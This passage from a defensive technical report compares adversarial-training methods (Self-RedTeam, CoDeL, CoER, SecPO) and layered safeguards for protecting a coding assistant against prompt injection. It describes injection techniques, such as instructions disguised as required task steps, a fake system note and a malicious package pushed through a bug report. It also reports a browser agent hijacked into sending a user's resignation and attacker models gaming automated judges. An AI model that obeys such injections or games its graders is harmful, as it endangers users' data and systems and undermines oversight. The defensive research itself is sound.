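| Harmless XSTest questions answered | 95.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% |

The advantage over defender-only training varied between models. Self-RedTeam did better on 8 of the 11 fixed benchmarks for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, 7 for the 14-billion one, 4 for the 7-billion one and 2 for Llama 3.1 8B. It reduced ASR on WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest for all four models. WildJailbreak also supplied the seeds, so that test was close to the training data.

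The defence was weakest against attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns. One such method, X-Teaming, succeeded against the original 14-billion-parameter model 76% of the time and against the trained one 66% of the time. Self-RedTeam's attacker can send only one message, so training never exposes the defender to this kind of attack.

Training took two to four hours on four high-end GPUs. Using one model as both attacker and defender saves memory, but the company would then deploy a model that had also learned to write jailbreaks. Training a separate attacker model avoids this.

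### The equilibrium theorem and its assumptions

Liu and colleagues prove that if the two policies reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to every prompt scores at least zero, which they count as safe. Suppose some prompt still produced an unsafe response, with a score of −1. An attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the average at −1, so the equilibrium score would also have to be −1. But a defender that refused everything would score at least zero, so the defender could do better by switching to constant refusal, which is impossible at an equilibrium.

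The researchers acknowledge that the theorem does not prove that training reaches an equilibrium. Their trained 14-billion-parameter model still failed on more than a third of the WildJailbreak attacks, so it was far from the result the theorem describes.

The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed response to each prompt, but language models' responses are usually partly random. For such a model, the proof shows only that the average score for each prompt is not negative. A model that gave a harmful answer one time in five and a perfect one otherwise would average 0.6, yet an attacker who could repeat the prompt would soon get the harmful answer.

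The proof also requires that the defender can refuse every request and never score below zero by doing so. But when the researchers extend the theorem to the rewards they use in training, they restrict the defender to policies that do not refuse benign requests, which rules out constant refusal. They could instead base the proof on a defender that refuses only harmful requests and answers the rest safely. They would then have to assume that the model can learn to tell harmful requests from benign ones, which is most of what the training is supposed to achieve.

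Finally, "safe" here means safe according to the judge. If the judge misclassifies a harmful response as harmless, the attacker gets no reward for finding it and training does not push the defender to avoid it. The reward table has a similar gap, since a harmful response to a benign prompt can score zero. To check that their results do not depend on one judge, the researchers also trained a model with Qwen3Guard. It did slightly better on 8 of the 11 benchmarks than the model trained with WildGuard, but both judges could still misclassify the same responses.

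The theorem gives a reason to train both sides, but the company should not treat it as a safety guarantee. It also covers only attacks that the attacker in the game can make. Training against an attacker that writes only single chat messages does not prepare the coding assistant for instructions hidden in a bug report.

### CoDeL and attacks that the agent notices late

An agent that reads a hostile bug report should ignore the injected instruction and still fix the bug. *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, September 2026) trains agents to do both. It starts with a test of existing defences on 48 attacks from AgentDojo. The researchers made each attack less conspicuous without changing its goal, its position or the tool it was meant to misuse.

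The attack success rate (ASR) rose for every defence tested: from 6.2% to 20.8% for Meta-SecAlign (a model trained on pairs of good and bad responses), from 14.6% to 33.3% for PIGuard (which filters incoming text), and from 8.3% to 54.2% for TSGuard (which checks the agent's steps). A low ASR on a standard benchmark may therefore mean only that the attacks were easy to spot.

CoDeL searches for attacks that take the agent a long time to act on. If the injected text appears at step t_inj and the agent first departs from the user's task at step t_dev, the latency is:

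Λ = t_dev − t_inj

Dividing Λ by the length of the attacked session or of the same task without an attack, whichever is longer, gives a number between 0 and 1. For example, if the text appears at step 2, the agent departs from its task at step 5, and the longer session has 10 steps, the result is 3/10, or 0.3.

A language model, GLM-5.2, proposes attacks, and a tree search selects which ideas to develop further. The search scores each branch of the tree by multiplying its success rate by its average latency, and adds a bonus for branches it has rarely tried. For example, if it has tried two branches equally often, it chooses one that succeeds 40% of the time with a latency of 0.5 (a score of 0.20) over one that succeeds 80% of the time with a latency of 0.1 (a score of 0.08).

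The defender first learns from corrected examples and then trains by reinforcement learning on the attacks that still work. Language models judge each step of its work separately for safety and progress:

| Reward | Good | Intermediate | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | +2.00: resists the injection | −0.50: unclear | −8.00: obeys the injection |
| Progress | +1.20: advances the user's task | −0.15: harmless detour | −2.50: wastes the step |
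| Format | 0: valid | −0.25: key fields missing | −0.50: unreadable |

An agent that resists the injection and continues its task gets 3.20. One that resists but stops working gets −0.50, so refusing to do anything is not a good strategy.

The researchers chose the penalty of −8.00 by asking when an agent should decline to act. Acting earns 3.20 if the content is benign and −10.50 if it is an attack, while declining and stopping earns −0.50 either way. If p is the probability of an attack, the two choices are equally good when:

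3.20 × (1 − p) − 10.50 × p = −0.50

This gives p = 27%, so the agent should decline when p is higher. However, the calculation is a poor guide to what the agent learns, because the training algorithm, GDPO, compares eight responses to the same situation and rescales each reward by its average and spread within the group. If six responses resist the injection and two obey it, the six get safety scores of about +0.58 and the two get about −1.73, whether the penalty is −8.00 or −5.00. The size of the penalty matters only when some responses in the group are unclear.

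On AgentDojo, CoDeL reduced the ASR of Qwen2.5-7B from 36.4% to 4.2%. It also raised utility under attack, the share of attacked tasks that the agent completes without obeying the attacker, to 83.1%. The table includes versions of CoDeL with one part missing:

| Defence | ASR | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 63.2% | 43.2% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 6.8% | 45.6% | 60.2% |
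| CoDeL, fixed attacks | 9.7% | 70.4% | 76.2% |
| CoDeL, no safety reward | 23.7% | 64.7% | 40.7% |
| CoDeL, no progress reward | 11.9% | 57.4% | 49.2% |
| CoDeL | 4.2% | 77.9% | 83.1% |

The gains in utility are more convincing than the small differences in ASR. In a check, the judge wrongly counted two of 40 failed AgentDojo attacks as successes, an error rate of 5%. If the same judge scored the final tests, it could not reliably distinguish an ASR of 4.2% from one of 6.8%, or even from zero. On Llama 3.1 8B, Meta-SecAlign had a lower ASR than CoDeL (2.5% versus 5.1%), but CoDeL's utility under attack was again higher (79.7% versus 61.0%).

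The researchers froze one side at a time to find out what each contributed. Against a fixed set of attacks, the defender's training ASR fell from 40.4% to 4.5% in three rounds, leaving it little more to learn. Against a frozen defender, the attacker's success rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%, or to 51.0% when the search ignored latency. So the search finds weaknesses that a fixed set would miss, and taking latency into account helps it do so.

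Two test suites that adapt their attacks to the defence were harder. CoDeL's ASR was 8.1% on AutoDojo and 12.4% on ASPI, compared with 18.9% and 17.5% for Meta-SecAlign. A full training run took about 14 hours on eight GPUs and cost about $20 in calls to the attacker model, which the software company can easily afford. The researchers tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a company with a larger model would have to test the method itself.

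### CoER and learning from safe examples

CoDeL's attacker places one injection in each session, while the attacker in *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) can place several and revise each one after seeing how the agent responded to the last. This is like a stranger adding comments to a bug report while the assistant is working on it.

CoER gives the attacker 1 point for a successful attack and 0.05 for a valid one that fails. The defender gets 1 point for completing the task safely, −0.2 for staying safe without completing it, and −1 for obeying the attacker, even if it also completes the task. The game is general-sum, not zero-sum, because a failed attack earns the attacker the same amount whether or not the defender completes the task. Automatic checks of the agent's actions or the final state of its tools determine the outcome.

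Training has three stages. The attacker first learns from successful attacks by stronger models. Both sides then train by reinforcement learning against either the latest or an earlier version of each other. Finally, the trained attackers attack two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the defender learns to imitate the sessions in which these models finished the task safely.

The researchers tested the defender, based on Qwen3.5-9B, on 1,187 adaptive attacks:

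| Training | ASR | Attacked tasks completed safely | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 39.6% | 77.9% |
| Reinforcement learning against fixed attacks | 31.0% | 46.7% | 75.6% |
| Both sides, latest opponents only | 28.1% | 52.9% | 80.0% |
| Both sides, latest and past opponents | 25.8% | 54.8% | 79.2% |
| The same, then copying safe examples | 0.2% | 76.2% | 80.5% |

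Most of the improvement came from the last stage. The rewards may be one reason reinforcement learning achieved less. By the calculation used for CoDeL, an agent choosing between acting and stopping should act unless the probability of an attack, p, is above 60%, because the expected reward for acting, 1 − 2p, equals the −0.2 reward for stopping when p is 0.6. This encourages the agent to take far more risk.

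The game still helped in the last stage, because the trained attackers led to better examples and the defender had a better starting point. Copying safe examples collected under fixed attacks reduced the untrained model's ASR only to 15.0%, while copying examples collected under the trained attackers reduced it to 6.0%. When the defender already trained in the game copied these same examples, its ASR fell to about 0.2%.

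That figure comes from a single attacker that the researchers trained from the same base model as the defender. In 5.0% of cases, at least one of eight attempts by four earlier attackers succeeded. On AgentLAB, where GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks, ASR was 14.1%, only slightly below the 15.8% before the final stage. The company should therefore test its trained assistant against attackers built on other models, since one attacker can miss weaknesses that another finds.

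### Reinforcement learning in deployed agents

OpenAI and Anthropic use reinforcement learning to defend their products against prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained to find injections against the company's browser agent. The attacker tries each idea in a simulator, reads the agent's private reasoning and revises the attack. In one attack, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained the agent against such attacks and released the new version to all Atlas users, but wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

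OpenAI later scaled up this approach with GPT-Red, an attacker that trains alongside many different defenders. *GPT-Red*, by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), reports that this training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent flagship model. The attacker may alter only text that a real attacker could control, such as one search result, and gets no reward for an invalid attack. OpenAI's July announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that the model found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI does not release GPT-Red, which keeps outside attackers from using it.

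The company then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The results varied widely between tests:

- GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the user tries to override the system prompt.
- When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 through tool outputs in a copy of a public competition, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded.
- On attacks, data sets and a whole domain that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the set.

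The last result is the most relevant to the software company, whose bug reports will differ from anything in OpenAI's training data. OpenAI kept coding with tools out of training, and that is the assistant's job. The tests were deliberately hard, and one set consisted of the attacks that had worked best on earlier models. OpenAI also reports that the training did not reduce GPT-5.6's normal capabilities or make it refuse legitimate requests.

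PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Anthropic exposes Claude to prompt injections in simulated web pages during training and rewards it for identifying and refusing them. Anthropic reported that when an attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 in browser use was about 1% with its new safeguards, which it called a "meaningful risk".

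In May 2026, according to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's documentation, 31.5% of attempts to hijack Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded without the safeguards around the model, and 0.5% succeeded with them. Training had helped, since the rate for the earlier Sonnet 4.6 was 50.7%, but the model on its own was still easy to hijack. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites an attack success rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

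Repeated attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of an agent that operates a graphical interface, published in February 2026, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Willison (2026), a software developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, thinks that the companies' training makes attacks much harder. He still advises against deploying any system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, because even 6,000 failed attempts do not guarantee that a better attacker would fail. The coding assistant therefore still needs its sandbox and credential broker, however well the trained model performs.

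### How the training can fail

A model can lower its attack success rate by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. Liu and colleagues tested LLM-LAT, another form of adversarial training, on Llama 3.1 8B. It stopped nearly all harmful responses, but the share of harmless XSTest questions that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. Self-RedTeam had a milder version of this problem. Without hidden reasoning, the same Llama model answered only 52.8% of benign requests that looked like jailbreaks, compared with 85.2% when it could reason first.

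If benign utility falls along with the attack success rate (ASR), the assistant may be learning to refuse harmless work. The company should therefore measure both after every round of training, and the benign utility test should include harmless bug reports that mention exploits, passwords and package installation. If the assistant starts to reject these reports, the training needs more benign tasks or a larger reward for completing them.

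The attacker is rewarded when the judge decides that an attack worked, and fooling the judge is sometimes easier than making an attack work. In one OpenAI training task that forbade emojis and symbols, the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the automatic grader counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers often exploited such ambiguous cases. In jailbreak training, the researchers also had to reject attacks that already contained the forbidden content and only asked the model to translate it.

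A sudden rise in the attacker's reward is a reason to read some of the winning attacks. If a person or a second judge disagrees with many of the scores, the defender is learning from wrong scores. Scoring is easier for the coding assistant because software can check most of the outcomes that matter. The company can place a fake key in the training sandbox and record whether the key leaves the sandbox, or check whether the assistant requested a package outside the approved list. It needs a language model as judge only for less definite outcomes, such as a misleading message to a colleague.

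An attacker that finds one reliable trick gains little from trying others, so its attacks can lose variety. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues observed in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that automated methods tended to produce either varied attacks or effective ones, but rarely both. In the Self-RedTeam experiments, 86.3% of attacks used the same tactic when the attacker trained against a fixed defender. When both sides learned, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

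Even when both sides are trained, the attacker can settle on a narrow class of attacks, as it often did in OpenAI's early experiments with a single defender. Adding defenders with different strengths forced it to look for each one's weaknesses. The company can check for this by sorting a sample of each round's attacks by tactic. If one tactic dominates, it can add another model as a defender or start the attacker from different examples.

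As the attacker moves on to new methods, the defender stops practising against the old ones and may become vulnerable to them again. The latest training scores would not show this, because they measure the defender only against the current attacker. CoER therefore keeps earlier attackers in training. The benefit was modest in its tests, but storing old attackers takes few resources.

The company should save a copy of the attacker after each round and run every saved copy against each new version of the assistant. If an old attacker starts to succeed again, its attacks should go back into the training data before the new version replaces the old one.

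## Training the model on attacks found by search

A live game requires training a second model, which may end up using only one trick or learn to fool the judge. Instead, the company can have an existing language model keep rewriting an injection until it works against the current assistant. Each injected input goes into the training data with two responses, a secure one that does the user's task and an insecure one that follows the injection. Training makes the secure response more likely relative to the insecure one.

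### Direct preference optimisation

The standard way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from reinforcement learning. They began with the usual objective:

max over π of E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here π is the model in training, x is the input, y is the response and r is the reward. The reference model π_ref is normally a frozen copy of the model from before training. The KL divergence measures how far π's probabilities have moved from π_ref's, and β sets the strength of the penalty for that change.

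This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The best policy starts with the reference's probabilities and increases them for responses with a high reward. Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is impractical, but it disappears later. Solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log[ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

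Under the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, the probability that a judge prefers response y_w to response y_l is σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)). Both responses answer the same input, so Z(x) cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. With the model in training in place of π*, the DPO loss is:

m = β log[ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β log[ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ]

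loss = −log σ(m)

The margin m measures how much more strongly the model in training favours y_w over y_l than the reference does. DPO needs no separate reward model and generates no new responses during training. The size of each update is proportional to σ(−m), so a pair with a large positive margin has almost no further effect.

### Why Meta-SecAlign failed against adaptive attacks

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, used DPO to defend against prompt injection. One of their examples pairs the instruction "Given a dish name, provide a recipe" with the data "Omelette". They insert an instruction from another example, "What are the origins of yoga?", before or after the data. The undefended model writes the secure response when given only the recipe request and the insecure response when given only the yoga question, so nobody has to write or label responses by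 hand.

The position of the injection in the training examples matters. When the researchers always put it at the end, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model learned to ignore the last instruction, even if it was the user's, and completed only 15.5% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks. When they put about half of the injections at the beginning, the model completed 84.5%.

Meta-SecAlign did well against fixed attacks. On Qwen3.6-27B, it reduced the attack success rate (ASR) on AgentDojo from 26.7% to 2.2%. Its developers acknowledge that adaptive attacks still get through, and it made almost no difference against a persistent attacker in tests that Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) reported in *SecOPD*. They used PISmith, which trains an attacker model against each defence. On SEP, a benchmark of simple text tasks, PISmith succeeded within ten attempts on 94.0% of the examples, compared with 97.9% for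 the undefended model. On AgentDojo, with 800 attempts per task, the ASR was 78.8% with Meta-SecAlign and 81.3% without it.

In *SecPO* (October 2026), Chen and colleagues trace this failure to two causes. One is that the training injections were too simple. A sudden question about yoga in a recipe request is easy to recognise, but a model that learns to ignore such questions may still obey an instruction disguised as part of the task.

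The other cause is that DPO penalises the model for moving away from the reference model on injected inputs. The reference is the undefended model, which follows injected instructions, so the penalty pulls the model back towards the behaviour that the training is meant to remove.

### Deriving the SecPO loss

Secure preference optimisation (SecPO) replaces this reference with an imaginary ideal model, the oracle, which meets two requirements:

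1. **Security.** An injection makes no difference to the oracle's responses: π_oracle(y | x_inj) = π_oracle(y | x_clean).
2. **Utility.** On a clean input, the oracle behaves like the undefended model: π_oracle(y | x_clean) = π_undef(y | x_clean).

Together they give:

π_oracle(y | x_inj) = π_undef(y | x_clean)

Nobody has such an oracle, but the loss requires only its probabilities on the training inputs, which the researchers can calculate from the right-hand side. They have the undefended model and the clean input, because they made the injected input from the clean one. This would not work in deployment, where nobody can tell the assistant which part of a bug report to remove.

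Putting the oracle into the DPO margin gives the SecPO margin:

m = β log[ π(y_w | x_inj) / π_undef(y_w | x_clean) ] − β log[ π(y_l | x_inj) / π_undef(y_l | x_clean) ]

The loss is again −log σ(m). The only practical change is that the reference model now receives the clean input instead of the injected one.

Chen and colleagues prove that minimising this loss is equivalent to reinforcement learning with the oracle as the reference. The proof assumes unlimited data and model capacity, and preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model. They note that their training pairs may not meet the last condition, because the secure response is always preferred. The case for SecPO therefore depends mainly on experiments.

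### One pair under both losses

Suppose an engineer asks the model to summarise a bug report that contains an instruction to install a package. The secure response summarises the crash, and the insecure one installs the package. The next table gives the natural logarithm of each response's probability under the undefended model. Values closer to zero mean the response is more likely.

| Input to the undefended model | Secure response | Insecure response |
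|---|---|---|
| Clean report | −20 | −80 |
| Injected report | −60 | −20 |

The injection makes the undefended model strongly prefer the insecure response. Training starts from this model and gradually changes its probabilities on the injected report. With β = 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues used, the two losses develop as follows:

| Stage of training | Secure; insecure | DPO margin | DPO loss | DPO update weight | SecPO margin | SecPO loss | SecPO update weight |
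|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −60; −20 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | −10 | 10.00 | 1.00 |
| Partway | −40; −60 | 6 | 0.002 | 0.002 | −4 | 4.02 | 0.98 |
| Equal to the oracle | −20; −80 | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The margins in the middle row are:

- DPO: 0.1 × [(−40 + 60) − (−60 + 20)] = 6
- SecPO: 0.1 × [(−40 + 20) − (−60 + 80)] = −4

By this stage, DPO has almost stopped changing the model, because the model is already far more secure than the undefended reference. Under SecPO, the pair's weight is about 400 times as large, because the model is still much less secure than the oracle. The larger weight matters because a stronger injection could reverse a small preference for the secure response.

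For any single pair, both losses push the model in the same direction and differ only in strength. In this example, the two margins always differ by 10, which is β times the 100-point shift the injection caused in the undefended model's preference. An injection that caused no shift would give the same loss under both methods. SecPO therefore concentrates training on the injections that work, which a higher learning rate for DPO would not do.

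The effect also appeared in real training on Llama 3.1 8B. DPO lowered the average log-probability of insecure responses to about −400, and SecPO to about −700, with the same data in the same order.

### Searching for stronger attacks

To deal with the weak injections, Chen and colleagues search for a strong one for each of 19,157 training examples. The search for one example works as follows:

1. Eight parallel searches each start from a template, such as a claim of authority or an urgent correction.
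2. The current version of the model responds to each candidate.
3. A judge model scores each response from 1 to 10 for how far it went towards the injected goal, and suggests improvements.
4. An attacker model rewrites the eight candidates, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.

The search tries 240 candidates in total: eight starting candidates and 29 rounds of eight rewrites. It keeps the highest-scoring one, even if that one did not fully succeed. One of the resulting injections accompanies a request for a program that finds prime numbers. It is disguised as a system note and requires a "final validation step" of displaying an anagram of the word "fire".

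A mistake by the judge does less harm here than in a live game, because its score affects only which injection enters the training data. The secure response comes from the undefended model's answer to the clean input, so a wrong score produces a weaker example but does not reward bad behaviour.

Training Llama 3.1 8B this way took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours. That excludes the calls to the commercial attacker and judge models, which wrote and scored up to 4.6 million candidates. For the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the researchers reused the injections they had found against Llama, so they needed no new search, and training took 7 hours on 8 GPUs, or 56 GPU-hours. They also published the injections, so the software company could train its own model with a similar amount of compute, which would cost about $168 at a hypothetical $3 per GPU-hour.

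### Results on Qwen3.6-27B

Chen and colleagues tested the models with three adaptive attacks that they had not used in training. Genetic and TAP are search methods with up to 800 attempts per task, and PISmith has ten. DTaP is a large set of agent tasks with strong fixed injections. The table shows the ASR for each model:

| Test | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign (DPO, simple attacks) | DPO, stronger attacks | SecPO, stronger attacks |
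|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, Genetic | 100.0% | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| SEP, TAP | 100.0% | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| SEP, PISmith | 98.1% | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| AgentDojo, Genetic | 81.3% | 78.8% | – | 8.8% |
| DTaP, fixed | 50.8% | 45.9% | – | 7.6% |

The training data contained only simple text tasks, so the low attack success rates on AgentDojo and DTaP show that the resistance carried over to agents with tools. Attacks succeeded on 7 of 80 AgentDojo tasks (95% confidence interval 3.6% to 17.2%). Successful attacks also cost more, averaging $34.90 each compared with $5.92 against Meta-SecAlign. The higher cost might deter a casual attacker, but not one who wants a company's source code.

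Both changes helped, but their relative contributions varied by model and attack. Under the Genetic attack on SEP, the stronger training attacks reduced Llama's ASR from 89.1% to 29.2%, and the new loss reduced it further to 12.3%. On Qwen, the new loss made the larger difference, perhaps because Qwen was trained on injections optimised against Llama. Against PISmith, the stronger training attacks accounted for most of the gain on both models. The researchers did not run the adaptive AgentDojo attack on the DPO model trained on the stronger attacks, so how much each change contributed to the fall from 78.8% to 8.8% is unknown.

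The new loss did not help in every test. Chen and colleagues also tried two attacks on Llama that use the model's weights. When training used stronger attacks, replacing DPO with SecPO reduced the attack success rate of one from 8.7% to 5.8%, while the other's rose from 9.7% to 10.6%.

Training had little effect on ordinary work. Qwen's largest drop was 0.9 percentage points across the nine utility benchmarks, which cover science, mathematics, instruction following and tool use. The trained and undefended models both completed 71.7% of AgentDyn's replanning tasks. Meta-SecAlign completed 76.7%, which is only three more of the 60 tasks.

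The remaining failures are relevant to the coding assistant. Chen and colleagues read 147 successful attacks and found that many presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one, a project's README file listed creating and running an additional script as a requirement for the tests to pass. The trained model created and ran the script while also fixing the user's problem. In 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks, the agent still completed the user's task, so the user might not notice anything wrong. The researchers also warn that a false bug report could lead an agent to install a malicious package by making it seem necessary, even if the report contains no instruction.

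### Honest users and labelled text

SecPO assumes that the user is honest and that the system labels untrusted text. The orchestrator puts the bug report in a separate type of message, and training teaches the model not to follow instructions there. The orchestrator has to label script output, web pages and files from outside contributors the same way. If an engineer pastes a stranger's text into a request, the model receives it as a trusted instruction and SecPO offers no protection.

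SecPO does not cover jailbreaks because the derivation needs a clean version of every input. Removing an injection from a bug report still leaves a bug report, but in a jailbreak the harmful request is the user's own task, so removing it leaves nothing to answer.

Bug reports are also difficult because they contain legitimate instructions, such as the steps to reproduce a crash. Chen and colleagues trained the model to ignore injected instructions. They consider it a harder, open problem to make a model follow an instruction in the data only when it is consistent with the user's request. The AgentDyn result suggests that the trained model can still use information from untrusted text, but the company should check that it follows ordinary reproduction steps.

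### Choosing between search and a live game

Chen and colleagues chose search partly because they consider training an attacker alongside the defender "almost infeasible outside frontier industry labs". However, Zhang and colleagues, who work at a university, trained both in CoER with a 9-billion-parameter model. CoDeL, by Yang and colleagues, finds its attacks by search, so it doesn't need to train an attacker, and it updates only a small set of added weights in the defender. SecPO saves compute mainly because a company can reuse the published attacks. Reusing them takes 56 GPU-hours even for a model with 27 billion parameters.

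Training is also easier to keep stable when search is combined with preference pairs, because the attacker does not learn, so it cannot drift towards tricks that exploit the judge, and the labels do not change. The experiments in *SecOPD* show another advantage of comparing the model with its own behaviour on clean inputs. It makes this comparison for each token of a response, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives the whole response one score. If a response does the user's task and then obeys the injection, a single low score penalises both parts.

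Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B with each method on the same data:

| Training | ASR, PISmith | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 88.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 94.0% | 88.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.2% | 83.1% |
| SecOPD | 9.0% | 88.1% |

The reinforcement learning in this comparison used fixed injections, so the results do not show that a live game would lose as much utility. SecOPD's ASR was low against PISmith, but it was 86.7% when Chen and colleagues attacked the model with the Genetic method. Retraining the model on SecPO's stronger injections reduced the ASR to 34.4% against the Genetic method and 0.4% against PISmith. Strong training attacks therefore help whichever loss the company uses. SecOPD is also the better documented choice for models that reason before they answer, because Chen and colleagues switched reasoning off when they trained and tested Qwen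 with SecPO.

The best evidence for training the attacker and defender together comes from OpenAI. Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model, a frozen model that could test and refine its attacks, and a model that learned alongside the defender. The third attacker produced the most robust defender, and did so fastest. The second resembles SecPO's search, so search may miss weaknesses that a trained attacker would find. However, the test used direct injections by the user, which SecPO does not cover.

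A live game can also cover more kinds of attack, because it needs only a way to score the outcome, not a clean version of the input. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes such a game for jailbreaks, with separate models as attacker and defender. CoER's game also covers attackers who adapt during a task. SecPO's training examples each contain a single injection, but DTaP attacks that repeated an injection in several places succeeded against the trained model only 3.3% of the time.

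The coding assistant's users are employees and its main threat is hostile bug reports, so the company should start by training its own model on the published injections. It could instead deploy the checkpoint that Chen and colleagues released, but attackers could then practise on an exact copy. A live game becomes worthwhile if the company opens the assistant to outside users, if attackers can respond to the assistant during a task, or if testers keep finding attacks that the search misses.

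The company can also combine the two methods. The SecPO loss does not depend on how an injection was found, so an attacker trained in a live game could supply the injections as long as the company keeps the clean version of each input. The last stage of CoER combined trained attackers with fixed training examples in a similar way.

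## Combining the layers and counting the cost

The benefit of combining the four defences depends on which attacks each one stops that the others miss. Each defence also takes time, costs money or reduces the number of tasks the system completes, so the company must decide where another layer is worth having.

### One bug report through the full stack

Suppose a stranger reports a real crash in the company's parser. The stranger says that reproducing the crash requires a package called `parsefix`, links to it and recommends adding it to the product's dependency list. The report contains no suspicious phrase such as "ignore your instructions". An engineer asks the assistant to reproduce the crash and propose a fix.

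The sandbox, its firewall and the credential broker are in place before the model reads the report, and none of them depends on what the report contains. If someone has misconfigured the firewall, code in the sandbox could reach the attacker's server, and the company would have to rely on the later checks.

The orchestrator labels the report as untrusted and passes it to the model, while a probe scores the model's activations. The report resembles hundreds of genuine ones, so the score is normal and the task continues. Only the model's training can now keep it from following the attacker's suggestion.

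The report presents the package as a necessary step in the engineer's task. Many of the attacks that still succeeded against the SecPO-trained model used this disguise. If it works here too, the company has to assume from then on that anything the assistant produces may serve the attacker.

The assistant writes a script that installs `parsefix` and runs the parser. The static check compares the package with the approved list, finds no match and blocks the script. If the attacker had disguised the installation well enough to pass this check, the firewall would have blocked the download. If the package had reached the mirror, its code would run in a microVM with no credentials and no route to the internet. It could read the source code there and write to the output folder. To get further, it would have to escape from the microVM, and the host should contain nothing else of value.

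The tool-call detector receives a record of the session, including an attempt to install a package whose name first appeared in a stranger's report. Such attempts are rare in harmless sessions, so the detector flags this one, and the orchestrator withdraws the assistant's permission to install packages or send messages and shows the engineer the reason. If the detector missed the attempt, the assistant would keep those permissions.

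In either case, the assistant can still propose a patch, which fixes the crash and adds `parsefix` to the dependency list. The broker checks the repository and branch, then holds the patch until an engineer has specifically reviewed the new dependency. If the broker failed to hold the patch, the engineer might still notice the extra line during ordinary review. If the engineer approved the patch, the attacker's package could run wherever the product runs.

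The obstacles differ according to what the attacker wants:

| Attacker's goal | Limits that hold even if the model obeys the attacker | What else could stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Steal the repository token | The token never enters the sandbox or the model's input | Little else is necessary |
| Send source code to an outside server | The firewall, internal-only name lookups and a mirror that accepts no uploads | Training, static analysis, the tool-call detector |
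| Run a malicious package | The approved mirror and the disposable microVM | Training, static analysis, the tool-call detector |
| Mislead a colleague | The broker contacts only the engineer who made the request | Training, the engineer's judgement |
| Plant a subtle flaw in the product | The assistant cannot merge its own patch | Training, static analysis, tests, the engineer's review |

The attacker's best option is probably to get the model to write a subtle flaw into a patch. This requires no package, network connection or unusual tool call, and static analysers often miss vulnerable code. The company would rely mainly on the model's training and the reviewer to catch the flaw. If it can afford one more measure, a second reviewer for patches from sessions that read text from strangers would probably help more than another prompt detector.

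### Why the layers come in this order

Limits come first because they work against attacks that nobody has recognised. In *Who Guards the Guard?* (2026), Quincozes, Souza and colleagues compared several ways of protecting an agent that reads files, web addresses and tables. One used fixed rules, such as a ban on private network addresses. Another used a language model to rewrite the agent's tool inputs and clean the outputs. In the first set of tests, the agent carried out a prohibited operation in 96 of 228 attacks without protection, 81 with the language model and none with the rules. The researchers developed the rules alongside these test cases, so the result overstates how well the rules work. Still, ordinary code can check a network address without interpreting language.

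Fast, cheap checks should generally run before slow, expensive ones. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* lists a delay of 19.3 milliseconds for a small classifier that looks for attacks in text, and 92.4 milliseconds for a larger version. A language model that reads the whole session takes much longer and costs more. If the classifier blocks an attack, the operator doesn't have to pay for the language model to check it.

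However, a cheap check should not be able to exempt a dangerous action from closer inspection. Quincozes and colleagues also built a hybrid, in which the rules ran first and a router called the language model only if the text matched certain patterns. No attack succeeded against it in the first set of tests. The researchers then froze the system and wrote 42 new attacks and 20 harmless cases:

| Protection | Attack success rate, new attacks | Harmless cases handled correctly |
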